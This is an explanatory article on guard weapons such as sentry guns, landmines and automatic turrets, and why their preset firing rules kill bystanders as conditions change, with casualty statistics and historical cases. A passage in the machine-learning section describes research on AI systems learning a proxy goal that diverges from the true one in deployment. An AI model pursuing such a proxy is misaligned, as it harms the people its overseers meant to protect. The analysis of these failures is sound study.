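# Weapons set to guard an area, and why they kill people they were never meant to harm

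## What is a weapon that guards an area, and how does it decide to fire?

Soldiers on both sides watch the demilitarised zone (DMZ), a strip of land about four kilometres wide between South Korea and North Korea. In the mid-2000s the South Korean firm Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1, a fixed post with cameras, a loudspeaker and a machine gun, to take over some of the watching. A 2007 photograph published by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch (2012) shows a test in which a man playing an enemy soldier surrenders in front of the gun. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), heat and motion detectors and low-light cameras would find a real intruder at up to two miles by day or one mile at night. The loudspeaker would then warn him. The software can detect a dropped weapon and raised hands. If he kept walking, the gun could open fire, but published accounts still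 disagree on whether a soldier would have to press the button.

The SGR-A1 is a guard weapon, meaning a weapon that someone sets to fire on whoever or whatever enters a given area. Other guard weapons include landmines, spring guns (firearms set off by a tripwire), self-firing devices on border fences, and the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles. In each case, someone chooses the place and the rule for firing before the person who gets shot arrives, perhaps years before. A changed circumstance is any difference between the situation when the weapon is set and the situation when it fires. A bystander is someone the weapon harms who is not the kind of person it was set against, such as a child or a rescuer.

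Diplomats and lawyers call many of these weapons autonomous weapon systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first issued in October 2025, applies the term to weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Such a weapon fires when its sensor readings match a target profile, a general pattern of features such as weight, heat, shape or speed. The profile describes a kind of thing, not a particular person, so the user does not choose, and probably will not know, whom the weapon will hit or when.

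### From activation to shot

A pressure mine follows the shortest version of the sequence. A soldier activates it by laying and arming it. The mine senses only weight. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, describes its information processing as generally just a switch triggered by pressure from above. Sensing, matching and firing are therefore almost one event, and the mine gives no warning that might let someone turn back.

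A sentry gun goes through more steps before it fires. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that such guns recognise targets chiefly by heat and motion. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reported that the SGR-A1 also has pattern-recognition software that separates humans from animals and objects. This shows that someone is there but not who it is, and SIPRI's survey found that these guns cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Identification therefore depends on challenging the person. According to the website *DMZ Tech & Robots*, a weak source, the SGR-A1 uses voice recognition and expects an access code from anyone who approaches. A person who cannot give it may face an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire.

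The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships at short range, uses radar to identify targets by their movement. According to SIPRI, its control system computes whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within preset limits that the crew can adjust. If the object meets these criteria, the gun can fire. Lin and colleagues write that the system automatically searches for, detects and tracks targets, evaluates the threat, fires, and assesses whether the target has been destroyed.

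Many missile-defence systems use something like the Korean access code. They send a radio query to an approaching aircraft, and a friendly one replies. This equipment is uncommon on close-in guns like the Phalanx. Both the query and the code can positively identify only friends, because whoever fails to reply may be an enemy or may never have been given the answer. A profile of movement identifies missiles fairly well, because few other things fly at a ship that fast. Detecting a human being in an area reliably identifies an enemy soldier only while nobody else enters it.

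### Where a person comes in

Designers can put a person between the match and the shot. Under operator approval, called "human in the loop" in the literature, someone must authorise each shot. Under operator veto, or "human on the loop", the weapon fires by itself unless someone stops it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody supervises the weapon in real time.

The Super aEgis II, a gun turret that the South Korean company DODAAM completed in 2010, can offer all three. DODAAM originally intended it to carry out every step without human help, including the spoken warning. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM revised it. In the approval mode, the operator now enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives the firing command by hand. The company said that all its users had chosen this mode; they reportedly include Qatar and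 the United Arab Emirates, where the turrets protect air bases. This claim comes from the manufacturer, and the mode is a setting that someone looking at the turret from outside could not identify.

The speed of the target also limits how much control an operator can have over firing. SIPRI's researchers assume that close-in guns normally fire unless an operator stops them, since these guns are the last defence against a missile that is seconds away. An operator has more time to decide when the target is a person walking towards a fence.

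The legal term "autonomous weapon system" does not cover all three modes. A sentry gun under operator approval still guards an area, but it falls outside the Red Cross definition because each shot needs a new human act. That definition does cover a gun under operator veto. The US Department of Defense's definition, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes in full, expressly includes weapons that an operator can override.

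The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons because its definition depends on what happens after activation, not on how sophisticated the mechanism is or whether it contains artificial intelligence. Once a soldier has armed a mine, a sensor reading that matches a general profile sets it off, with no human act in between. Under the laws of war, the person who activates such a weapon, whether a mine or a computerised gun, has to think ahead about every strike it might make.

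Some writers have reservations about this. Lin and colleagues grant that a mine may count as autonomous but refuse to call it a robot, because then a tripwire would have to be one too. The U.S. Army article *Seeking the ethical robot* includes land mines among existing autonomous systems only "by certain definitions". Lundgren and Wood complain that the broad definition, which the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share, covers so many different things that it confuses most discussions; on a strict reading it might even cover attack dogs. They would keep it as a base, limit it to machines, and add finer categories.

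Narrower definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on wording close to the American definition, but limited to systems capable of causing loss of life. The broad definition is more useful for explaining why guard weapons kill the wrong people. A mine and a computer-controlled gun are very different machines, but both respond to whoever arrives by applying a rule that someone set beforehand.

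### The sentry guns

The idea of an armed robot guard is older than the Korean machine. In 1983 Robot Defence Systems, a company in Thornton, Colorado, began work on PROWLER (Programmable Robot Observer With Logical Enemy Response), the first robotic sentry for outdoor use. It was a six-wheeled vehicle that looked like a miniature tank and carried two machine guns and a grenade launcher. PROWLER remained an experiment, and the company has since gone out of business.

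South Korea's government first funded the SGR-A1 in 2003, and Samsung Techwin and Korea University had prototypes by 2006. Samsung advertised it as a way to avoid the gaps in guarding that occur when human guards are tired or the weather is bad. If StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) is right, the country halted its plan to replace guards along parts of the border after a year-long test, because the sensors failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross.

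It is unclear what happened next, partly because the project is secret. Army Technology, citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, reported a new trial in 2010 at a guard post on the southern side of the DMZ. StrategyPage's *Korea* (2026) dates the installation of unmanned towers with sensors and machine guns along the DMZ to the same year. In 2015 Velez-Green cited reports of several working units. In 2017, however, SIPRI listed the SGR-A1 as already retired. It also held that no such gun had ever stood inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, although the army had tested the gun in Afghanistan and Iraq. Some of these accounts may conflict only over where the edge of the zone runs, since a gun just outside can cover ground inside, but the other conflicts remain unresolved.

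The sources agree much more closely about the firing rule. According to Lin and colleagues, anyone who enters the DMZ automatically counts as an enemy, so the machine doesn't need to tell friend from foe. Velez-Green writes that Samsung's engineers programmed it that way. He defends the choice, arguing that the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it, and that most North Korean refugees travel through China, Laos and Thailand instead. He would not allow the same rule on the US-Mexico border, where the vast majority of people who cross illegally pose no military threat.

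His argument is about the base rate, the share of hostile people among all who enter an area in a given period. He takes it to be close to 100 per cent in the DMZ, which is probably too high. The sensors in the year-long test that ended in autumn 2007 reportedly missed refugees, among others, which suggests that some refugees do come that way. StrategyPage also mentions a South Korean criminal who tried to escape arrest by crossing. Neither a refugee nor a fugitive would know the access code.

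The best-known dispute about the SGR-A1 is whether it can fire by itself. Lin, Abney and Bekey wrote in 2008 that either a soldier or the robot, in a fully automatic mode, can fire the gun, but their passage cites no test or technical document. Major news outlets and the roboticist Ronald Arkin have reported the same, and Velez-Green considers the reports reliable. He also cites a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make that decision, but that one word is weak evidence.

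Samsung has repeatedly denied that its robots can fire automatically. In 2007 the company insisted that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* repeats the assurance that a human, in a remote bunker, must fire the weapon, but it also cites experts who suggest that an operator could alter the robot to fire on its own. Velez-Green argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could risk admitting to an automatic mode after so much bad press. That may be true, but it would only make the denials weak evidence against an automatic mode, not evidence that one exists.

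The Human Rights Watch caption deserves more weight. The organisation opposes autonomous weapons and had every reason to present this gun as one, but it called the robot a "precursor" that fires "if a human grants the command". SIPRI likewise found reports only of an alarm followed by human control, with at least two people, an operator and a commander, for each robot. On balance, the army seems to have used the gun with an operator approving its fire. The gun may have had an optional automatic mode, but none of these accounts documents its use.

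Israel's Sentry Tech, which the army began to install along the Gaza fence in 2007, has caused less argument on this point. Its Hebrew name means "sees-fires". Armoured gun stations stand some hundreds of metres apart and can cover a strip nearly 1,500 metres deep. One soldier in a distant control room works the gun, using information from cameras, ground sensors, radar, aircraft and drones. The system can find a person and keep its aim on them, but a human has to fire. The operator can first speak to the person through the station's audio equipment and watch how they react. Israeli sources have said that authorisation to kill takes less than two minutes and that the guns mostly fire warning shots, though they have killed people in Gaza.

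The Jaguar, a later Israeli machine, is a six-wheeled patrol robot with a machine gun, and it is less clear whether a person always decides when it fires. *Israel’s Newest High-Tech BorderGuard*, in The National Interest, describes it as normally under remote control, and an Israeli soldier says in a video that someone in the control room always handles a threat. But the article also quotes the defence journalist Arie Egozie, who writes that "pre-programmed scenarios" let the vehicle fire autonomously where necessary. The article gives no example of this happening.

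### Turrets and waiting drones in 2025 and 2026

Weapons that fire automatically at missiles and aircraft have long been common. In 2017 SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, but only three models of sentry gun, all from Israel or South Korea. The ICRC says armies now typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene. It describes mines as an exception, which armies have used with far less restraint and with consequences it calls unacceptable.

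Many armed turrets have come into use in the war in Ukraine, and the automatic ones in the reports cited here shoot at drones. In May 2025 Ukraine presented Sky Sentinel, a turret credited with downing a Shahed attack drone without human input. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reported in October 2026 that automated turrets had also shot down a faster, jet-powered type. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reported that more than a dozen of these turrets were near Kyiv.

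In the accounts of robots shooting at people, human operators control the robots. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how three aerial drones and two ground robots, all controlled by drone operators, killed five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines north of Dobropillya and taken cover in a few small buildings. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) reports that a single ground robot, the Droid TW 12.7, held a position for 45 days. This robot was also remotely controlled, and the 45-day figure doesn't show how many people it shot.

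In August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced combat trials of a small wheeled robot that carries two Kalashnikov rifles. InternetUA's *На фронті Сили оборони тестують нові роботизовані турелі з автоматами* (2026) repeats the ministry's statement that a special operations unit of the security service had already used it successfully. The ministry calls these successes confirmed, but it is also promoting the robots. Auto24's *На фронті випробовують роботів зі спареними автоматами Калашникова* (2026) describes the turrets as remotely controlled.

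The ministry's statement also mentions that the robots faced Russian ambushes with *zhduny* ("waiters"), drones that lie in wait for a target. If a pilot watches through the camera and launches the attack, a waiting drone is a remotely operated weapon. If its own sensors trigger the attack, it is a guard weapon in the full sense, similar to a mine. The statement doesn't specify how these drones fire.

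## Why does a firing rule that suited an area at first kill the wrong people later?

No sensor measures hostility, so the people who design and place a guard weapon have to assume that anyone who enters the area is an enemy. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, an entry in a reference work on military equipment, also reports this rule for the South Korean gun. The assumption may be correct when it is made, but it holds only as long as only enemies enter the area.

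In *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for the British weapons-scrutiny group Article 36, Richard Moyes describes the sensor reading as a "proxy" for the intended target. His example is the anti-personnel mine, which is meant for enemy soldiers. A common target profile for these mines is any weight over 10 kilograms, and an ordinary two-year-old weighs more than that. A child on foot won't set off an anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms, but a farmer's tractor will. Designers could narrow the profile further, though real targets might then fail to match it. A crude profile avoids that problem but makes safety depend on keeping other people out.

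The assumption also has to hold until the weapon fires, and whoever activates a guard weapon does not set when that will be. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out in SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) that the decision to use force is therefore made earlier than with traditional weapons, and is based on a guess about the circumstances at the time of the attack. In a second paper, Article 36 (2019) calls the result a "window of uncertainty".

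### Five ways for the situation to change

Suppose an army evacuates a village near the front and sets a gun on the hill above it to fire on anyone who comes up the road. In the first weeks, nearly everyone who comes is an enemy scout, and the rule works as the army intended. The village can then change in at least five ways that make the same rule kill the wrong people.

Different people may start to use the road, such as families who come back to feed their animals once the shelling moves further off. These families give off the same heat as the scouts and walk at about the same speed.

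The boundary may move. Suppose a commander worries that an orchard gives cover to attackers, so he widens a gun's arc of fire to include it and marks the new line on a map at headquarters. A woman who picked fruit there safely on Monday takes the same path on Tuesday and walks into the guarded area.

The conflict may end, or the place may no longer need guarding, while the gun is still on. Suppose a ceasefire begins at noon, but nobody has switched off the gun by one o'clock, when a soldier from the other side comes up the road to collect his dead. He is the kind of person the army set the gun to shoot, but shooting him no longer protects anything.

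A person's status may change after he has entered the area. If a scout drops his rifle and raises his hands at the first shot, the laws of war forbid anyone to attack him from then on. The ICRC notes that a person can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. It doubts that a machine could follow such changes, because in sensor data a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands may resemble one about to shoulder it and fire. Surrender also has no single agreed sign. Some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk, and a badly wounded man may lie still or gesture incoherently from pain.

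Objects can change status too, usually more slowly. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes it. A tank, by contrast, is a military object regardless of its recent use.

Finally, conditions may alter the sensor readings even when the people and the rule stay the same. The army adjusted the gun's software in January, when a warm body stood out clearly against the snow. By July the ground is nearly as warm as a body, and the software no longer distinguishes a man from a goat. The gun fires on a herd of goats and hits the boy herding them.

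### Malfunction and misfit

In the village the gun does what its makers built it to do. It would be malfunctioning if, for instance, a short circuit set it off when the road was empty. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) separates reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how well one can know what it will do in a particular circumstance. It also distinguishes knowing how a weapon works from knowing what the outcome will be. Anyone can understand how a pressure mine works without being able to foresee who will step on it.

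A misfit is harm done by a weapon that works properly in a situation its rule doesn't suit. Better engineering reduces malfunctions but can make misfits worse. If one mine in ten is a dud, one in ten farmers who step on a mine will be unhurt, but if the manufacturer eliminates duds, those farmers will be hurt too. A factory test won't reveal the problem, because it checks whether the mine explodes under the right weight, and a farmer is heavy enough to set it off.

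The goat herd is a borderline case. Many people would call it an error, because the software misinterprets a correct temperature reading from the heat sensor. It still makes sense to count it as a misfit, because nothing has broken and the gun would pass its January test again the following January.

### What happens to the numbers

An example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. The gun on the hill detects and fires on every person who comes up the road. At first, 90 per cent of them are hostile. Then the villagers return, and only 1 per cent of the people who come up the road are hostile. Now 99 per cent of the people the gun fires on are civilians, although it detects people as well as before, because the base rate of hostile entrants has fallen.

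Suppose the gun is given a sensor that tries to tell hostile entrants from civilians, and the gun then fires on 95 per cent of the hostile entrants and only 5 per cent of the civilians. Out of 100 people who enter after the villagers return, 1 is hostile and 99 are civilians. On average, the gun fires on 0.95 hostile people and 4.95 civilians, so about 84 per cent of the people it fires on are civilians.

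| Hostile share of those who enter | Civilian share of those fired on, if the gun fires on everyone | Civilian share of those fired on, with the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 32% |
| 1% | 99% | 84% |

The sensor still keeps the gun from firing on about 94 of every 99 civilians who come up the road, even though 84 per cent of the people it does fire on are civilians. But its early record was a poor guide to how it would perform after the villagers returned. An officer who watched the gun while nine in ten entrants were hostile would have seen about one civilian among every 170 people it fired on, and might reasonably have concluded that it hardly ever hit the wrong person. To keep civilians below half of those fired on after the villagers' return, the sensor would have to mistake fewer than 1 civilian in 100 for an enemy. To keep them below a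 tenth, it could mistake only about 1 in 1,000.

Moyes makes a similar point with a hypothetical weapon that strikes once, at the heat of a vehicle engine. He observes that its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. So even a commander who fully understands the weapon can't work out what it will hit without knowing about the traffic there.

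Time adds to the risk even if the base rate and the sensor stay the same. Suppose that a civilian enters once every five days on average, which is 0.2 entries a day, and that the sensor mistakes 5 per cent of civilians for enemies. The expected number of civilians fired on is then 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01 a day. If people arrive independently of each other and at a steady average rate, the chance that the gun fires on at least one civilian is

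P = 1 − exp(−rate × days × chance of error).

After a week the exponent is −0.07 and the risk is about 7 per cent. The risk rises to 26 per cent after 30 days and just over half after ten weeks. After a year the exponent is −3.65 and the risk is 97 per cent. The gun without the sensor fires on everyone, so its chance of error is 1 and the risk reaches 75 per cent in the first week.

*Target profiles* notes that the gap between what people intend and what the weapon does becomes more likely to cause an unintended outcome over time and over more encounters, and these figures illustrate that. They also suggest how a weapon can gain an undeserved reputation for safety. A one-week trial would probably end without harm to any civilian, and so would a second, so neither would reveal that the weapon would almost certainly kill a villager within a year.

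The real risk can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Families who move back for good raise the rate of entry, while villagers who have seen a neighbour killed may keep away. The sensor's errors may also not be independent. If it misreads the same person every time because of a limp or a load on her back, the risk depends heavily on whether she lives nearby. These complications change the percentages, but the risk keeps growing as long as civilians keep entering and the sensor can misread any of them.

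### The same problem in machine learning

Machine learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was designed or tested for and those it meets in use. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) applies the idea to weapons. A system trained in one environment can lose accuracy when the environment changes during a conflict, when an army changes its uniforms, or when the legal definitions behind the system's categories change.

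Researchers call a change like the villagers' return label shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes it as a change in how common each class is between training and use, while the features of each class stay the same. Scouts and villagers each look as they did before, but there are more villagers. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) points out that a fixed classifier's error rates within each class therefore stay the same too. A tester who measures only those two rates for the sensor on the hill can keep getting 95 and 5 per cent, and find nothing wrong, while the civilian share of the sensor's targets climbs from 0.6 to 84 per cent.

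A firing rule can become more dangerous to civilians even if enemies remain the same share of those entering the area. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example of a classifier that sometimes confuses three classes, A, B and C. If A is enemy soldiers, B is animals and C is civilians, the classifier recognises three-quarters of the soldiers, never takes an animal for a soldier, and takes a quarter of the civilians for soldiers. At first, half of all entrants are soldiers, a quarter are animals and a quarter are civilians, and six out of seven entrants labelled as soldiers are soldiers. Then civilians replace some of the animals, so that an eighth of entrants are animals and three-eighths are civilians. Soldiers are still half of all entrants, and the classifier still recognises three-quarters of them, but now only four out of five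 entrants labelled as soldiers are soldiers. An army that correctly estimates how many enemies are coming can therefore still misjudge how safe a guard weapon is if it hasn't asked who or what else enters the area.

The other changes in the village differ from label shift. In summer, the same kinds of people and animals give different heat readings, so the classifier's error rates change too. When the scout surrenders, his body heat and size stay the same, but no one may shoot him anymore. A method that corrects for a new mix of entrants would not help him.

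The army can't directly test whether the mix has changed unless somebody goes into the minefield and identifies the dead. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that a direct test for this kind of change, called label shift, needs true labels from before and after a system goes into use. Such labels are scarce even in hospitals, where doctors can often find out later which patients were really ill.

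The same work mentions an indirect method, which needs only the system's outputs and a table of its known error rates. This could work for the gun with the sensor, which fired on about 86 of every 100 people who came up the road when nine in ten were hostile, and fires on about 6 after the villagers' return. An analyst who saw that drop in the gun's log, and trusted the error rates, could infer that enemies had become rare. But by the time 100 people had passed, the gun would on average have fired on five civilians. The method can't detect the change for the gun that fires on everyone, because its log shows 100 out of 100 both before and after, so the weapons with the crudest rules, including mines, give the people who set them the least warning.

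The machine-learning paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also gives a formal account of how systems may learn to pursue a proxy goal in place of the true one. The two goals agree in most training situations, and the paper calls the situations where they disagree "distinguishing". It defines a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" as a move from training, where a share α of situations is distinguishing, to deployment, where a larger share β is. In the worst case, α is very close to zero and β is very close to one, so training gives almost no evidence of which goal the system has learned, even though the two goals disagree in almost every situation in deployment.

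The gun on the hill fits this definition closely. The army's true goal is to stop attackers, and the proxy is to stop whoever appears. While only scouts use the road, both goals require firing on the same people, so weeks of successful use are no evidence that presence is a good stand-in for hostility. Once the villagers are back, the two goals conflict nearly every time someone enters, because that person is usually a villager.

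A learning system differs from a mine in that it can pick up a proxy that nobody chose or knows about. The people who design a mine choose its proxy openly and can say in advance that it will fail when a civilian is on the path. They can foresee the problem more easily, but they have fewer ways to correct it. Training on more varied situations might improve a learning system, but it couldn't help a pressure switch, because a person's weight doesn't show which side he is on.

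### Don't human guards make the same mistake?

A sentry gun never tires, so it will keep applying its firing rule even after circumstances change and the rule is outdated. Human guards also shoot bystanders, and defenders of sentry guns can fairly ask whether machines are any worse. An article on the legal website Lawfare lists the weaknesses of the soldiers who watch the DMZ: laziness, low morale, exhaustion, and in battle also confusion, fear and a thirst for revenge. A robot has none of these, which is a good reason to expect it to miss fewer intruders and to commit no massacre out of anger. But these advantages have little to do with whether its rule still suits the area.

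The evidence on how people respond to a falling base rate is mixed. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 people without medical training to judge whether pictures of white blood cells showed an abnormal type that can be a sign of leukaemia. In each round, half of the first 120 pictures came from the abnormal categories, and then the share dropped to a fifth. When people saw after each answer whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal once such cells were rare. Without this feedback, that reluctance largely did not appear. Medical professionals showed the same pattern, with a smaller effect.

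Lyu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people who got no feedback began to judge neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. A sentry who fires at shapes in the dark and never learns who they were is in a similar position. Looking at pictures for two seconds is very different from guarding a road, though, and a sentry can call out a question. The research also shows that people become more cautious if someone simply tells them that targets are rare. A sergeant may therefore make his sentries more careful by telling them that the villagers are back, which he can't do with a mine.

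Such a warning is useless if soldiers' orders don't let them act on it. In 2025 Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, published accounts from troops who had served in the buffer zone along Gaza's edge. Middle East Eye quotes a reserve commander who said that anyone crossing a line the army had defined "is considered a threat and is sentenced to death". The Irish Times' *Gaza’s ‘death zone’* (2025) quotes an armoured corps officer who told his troops that the zone had no civilian population and that "There are no innocents." The army was then extending the zone beyond its earlier depth of 300 metres, so the officer was claiming that everyone was hostile on land that had only just come under the rule. Israel says it needs the zone to prevent another attack like that of 7 October 2023, in which 1,200 people died.

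The two reports draw on the same testimonies, so they don't independently confirm each other. Middle East Eye also cites a separate investigation by the newspaper Haaretz. In it, a senior officer described a "kill zone" elsewhere in Gaza where soldiers could shoot "anyone who enters". If these accounts are accurate, the soldiers were following much the same rule as a guard weapon. But the reserve commander said that company commanders made all kinds of decisions and that a great deal depended on who they were.

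On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police shot dead 48 people, 23 of them children, as they came home to Kafr Qasim, an Arab village in Israel close to what was then the border with Jordan. According to The Conversation, the local commander, Issachar Shadmi, had decided at one that afternoon to start the nightly curfew at five instead of nine. Many villagers were already out in the fields and did not know about the change. When his men asked what would happen to people caught outside, Shadmi reportedly answered with an Arabic phrase for the dead, "God have mercy on him". He later denied that the question had come up.

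In this case the boundary was a curfew, which was brought forward to five o'clock, and anyone outdoors after that was treated as hostile. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases court documents from Kafr Kassem massacre* reports that there had been directives to let returning residents into their homes if the curfew was brought forward to the afternoon. But the battalion commander ordered his men to shoot anyone outside and make no arrests, with no exception for returning residents.

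In the other villages under Shadmi's command, however, local officers held their fire, and nobody died. They had noticed that the people on the road were labourers who hadn't heard about the new hour, which a mine or an automatic gun could not have detected. The court that tried the border police cited these officers when it rejected a platoon commander's claim that he had had no choice. As *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013) recounts, the trial established the doctrine of the "manifestly unlawful order" in Israeli military law, which requires soldiers to refuse an obviously illegal order.

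## Whom do landmines kill, and how long after they were laid?

Landmines have a much longer casualty record than any other guard weapon. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has records of their victims going back to 1999. Its latest yearly report, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, counts 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and explosive remnants of war, which are shells, bombs and grenades that failed to explode or were left behind (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). The total for 2024 was 6,279.

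Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured for 2025. Apparently nobody recorded whether another 44 casualties survived. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties whose status (civilian, fighter or deminer) was known, down from 90 per cent in 2024. Nearly all the non-civilian casualties in 2024 were soldiers or other fighters, and 31 were deminers.

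### How many were children?

Children made up half of the civilian casualties in 2025 whose age was recorded, according to Teknisk Ukeblad and Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). Two other reports make the broader claim that children were half of all victims: taz's *Jedes zweite Opfer ein Kind* (2026) and *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a statement by the British mine-clearance charity MAG. The narrower version is the right one, because it matches how the International Campaign to Ban Landmines calculated its figure a year earlier. In its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), children were 46 per cent of civilian casualties of known age.

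For 2024, the choice between the two versions makes little difference. The campaign recorded 1,701 child casualties, 42 per cent of all casualties of known age, civilian or not. The 2,208 casualties of unknown age make a much bigger difference. If they were all adults, children made up only 27 per cent of the total, and if they were all children, 62 per cent.

Children's long-run share of civilian casualties is also uncertain. *Landmine Monitor 2025* puts it at over 40 per cent since 1999, while ABC News quotes 36 per cent from the 2026 edition. Adding a year in which children made up 50 per cent can't have lowered the average, so either the campaign changed its calculation or one of the figures is wrong.

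Only the mines in these totals are guard weapons, because unexploded shells were not set to guard an area. The campaign breaks down its 2024 figures by device, so the mines can be counted separately.

| Device, 2024 | All casualties | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 238 |
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 283 |
| Anti-vehicle mines | 157 | 8 |
| Mines of unspecified type | 761 | 142 |
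| Unexploded cluster munitions | 58 | 22 |
| Other explosive remnants | 1,431 | 945 |
| Unidentified mine or remnant | 255 | 63 |
| Total | 6,279 | 1,701 |

"Improvised mine" here means any home-made bomb that its victim sets off. Mines of all types caused 72 per cent of the casualties, but remnants caused more than half of those among children. Children made up 75 per cent of the people of known age killed or injured by remnants other than cluster munitions. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines doesn't give the equivalent share for mines, but it works out at about a quarter from the campaign's other numbers.

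Recorders also knew the age of 88 per cent of the people hit by these remnants, but of only 58 per cent of everyone else, so the published share of children gives too much weight to casualties from remnants. If the people of unknown age resembled the others in each group, children would be about 38 per cent of all casualties in 2024 instead of 42. The headline that half the victims are children therefore describes mines poorly, though children are still a quarter of mine victims, a large share for a weapon that armies set against soldiers.

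### What the count leaves out

The campaign has more than a dozen researchers, who mostly gather other people's records, such as governments' treaty reports, answers to questionnaires, media stories, and data from ACLED, a project that logs violent events around the world. It does not send them into danger or report from war zones. The campaign counts a casualty if the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle set off the device, so it excludes casualties of air strikes and shelling.

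Casualty counts depend heavily on which records exist. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar, using only data from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. By November, the campaign's figure for the same country and year was 1,891. For Nigeria, the preliminary figure was 296, while the government reported 577. Part of the gap for Nigeria comes from differences in which incidents are counted, since air strikes and artillery caused a third of the incidents in a UN dataset with the same total as the government's.

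Many countries at war have no working system for recording casualties, so the totals are minimums. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counted 293 casualties in Ukraine in 2024, and the UN human rights office counted 283. For Yemen, the campaign counted 265 and a separate monitoring project counted 260. The campaign takes the closeness of these counts as a sign that all the sources are missing the same people.

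Many of the people missing from the campaign's count are probably soldiers. The UN office and the Yemeni project both count civilians. If the campaign's total for everybody in Ukraine is only ten higher than a count of civilians, it can hardly include the soldiers killed or maimed by mines along a front that Russia has mined extensively. The 2025 data also suggest that soldiers are missing, because the civilian share of casualties of known status fell from 95 per cent in June to 84 per cent by November, as more records came in.

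The figures are good evidence that mines and explosive remnants hurt thousands of civilians a year. They are also commonly used to show what fraction of the people who set off mines are civilians, but they don't measure that. If armies don't disclose most of their mine casualties, the true fraction must be lower than 84 per cent, and nobody knows by how much.

### Syria and Myanmar

The two countries with the most casualties reached their totals by different routes.

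| Casualties | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 834 | 933 | 1,015 | 1,602 |
| Myanmar | 545 | 1,003 | 2,029 | 1,891 |

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell on 8 December 2024, and large numbers of people who had fled the war began to go home. *6 929 victimes des mines et restes de guerre dans le monde* (Saloum, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency, describes mines and unexploded munitions in residential areas, farmland, roads and public buildings. The UN's humanitarian office counted 463 casualties, including 158 deaths, from the start of December to the end of February. That is about 150 a month, twice the rate of 2023. A third of the casualties were children.

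Syria is in the same situation as the village in the previous section, but on a national scale. Casualties there could double without anyone laying another mine. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote *Landmine Monitor 2026*, calls Syria "a post-war crisis" and told the Associated Press that casualties are rising because people are returning.

The Syrian totals are weak evidence about guard weapons because they include remnants, to which UNICEF attributed 116 child casualties in December 2024 alone. Recorders may also have reached places after Assad's fall that had been closed to them. The state news agency blames Assad's government for laying the mines, but the agency now belongs to the government that replaced his, and several armed forces fought over the same ground. Even so, the timing of the casualties is hard to explain without the returning families.

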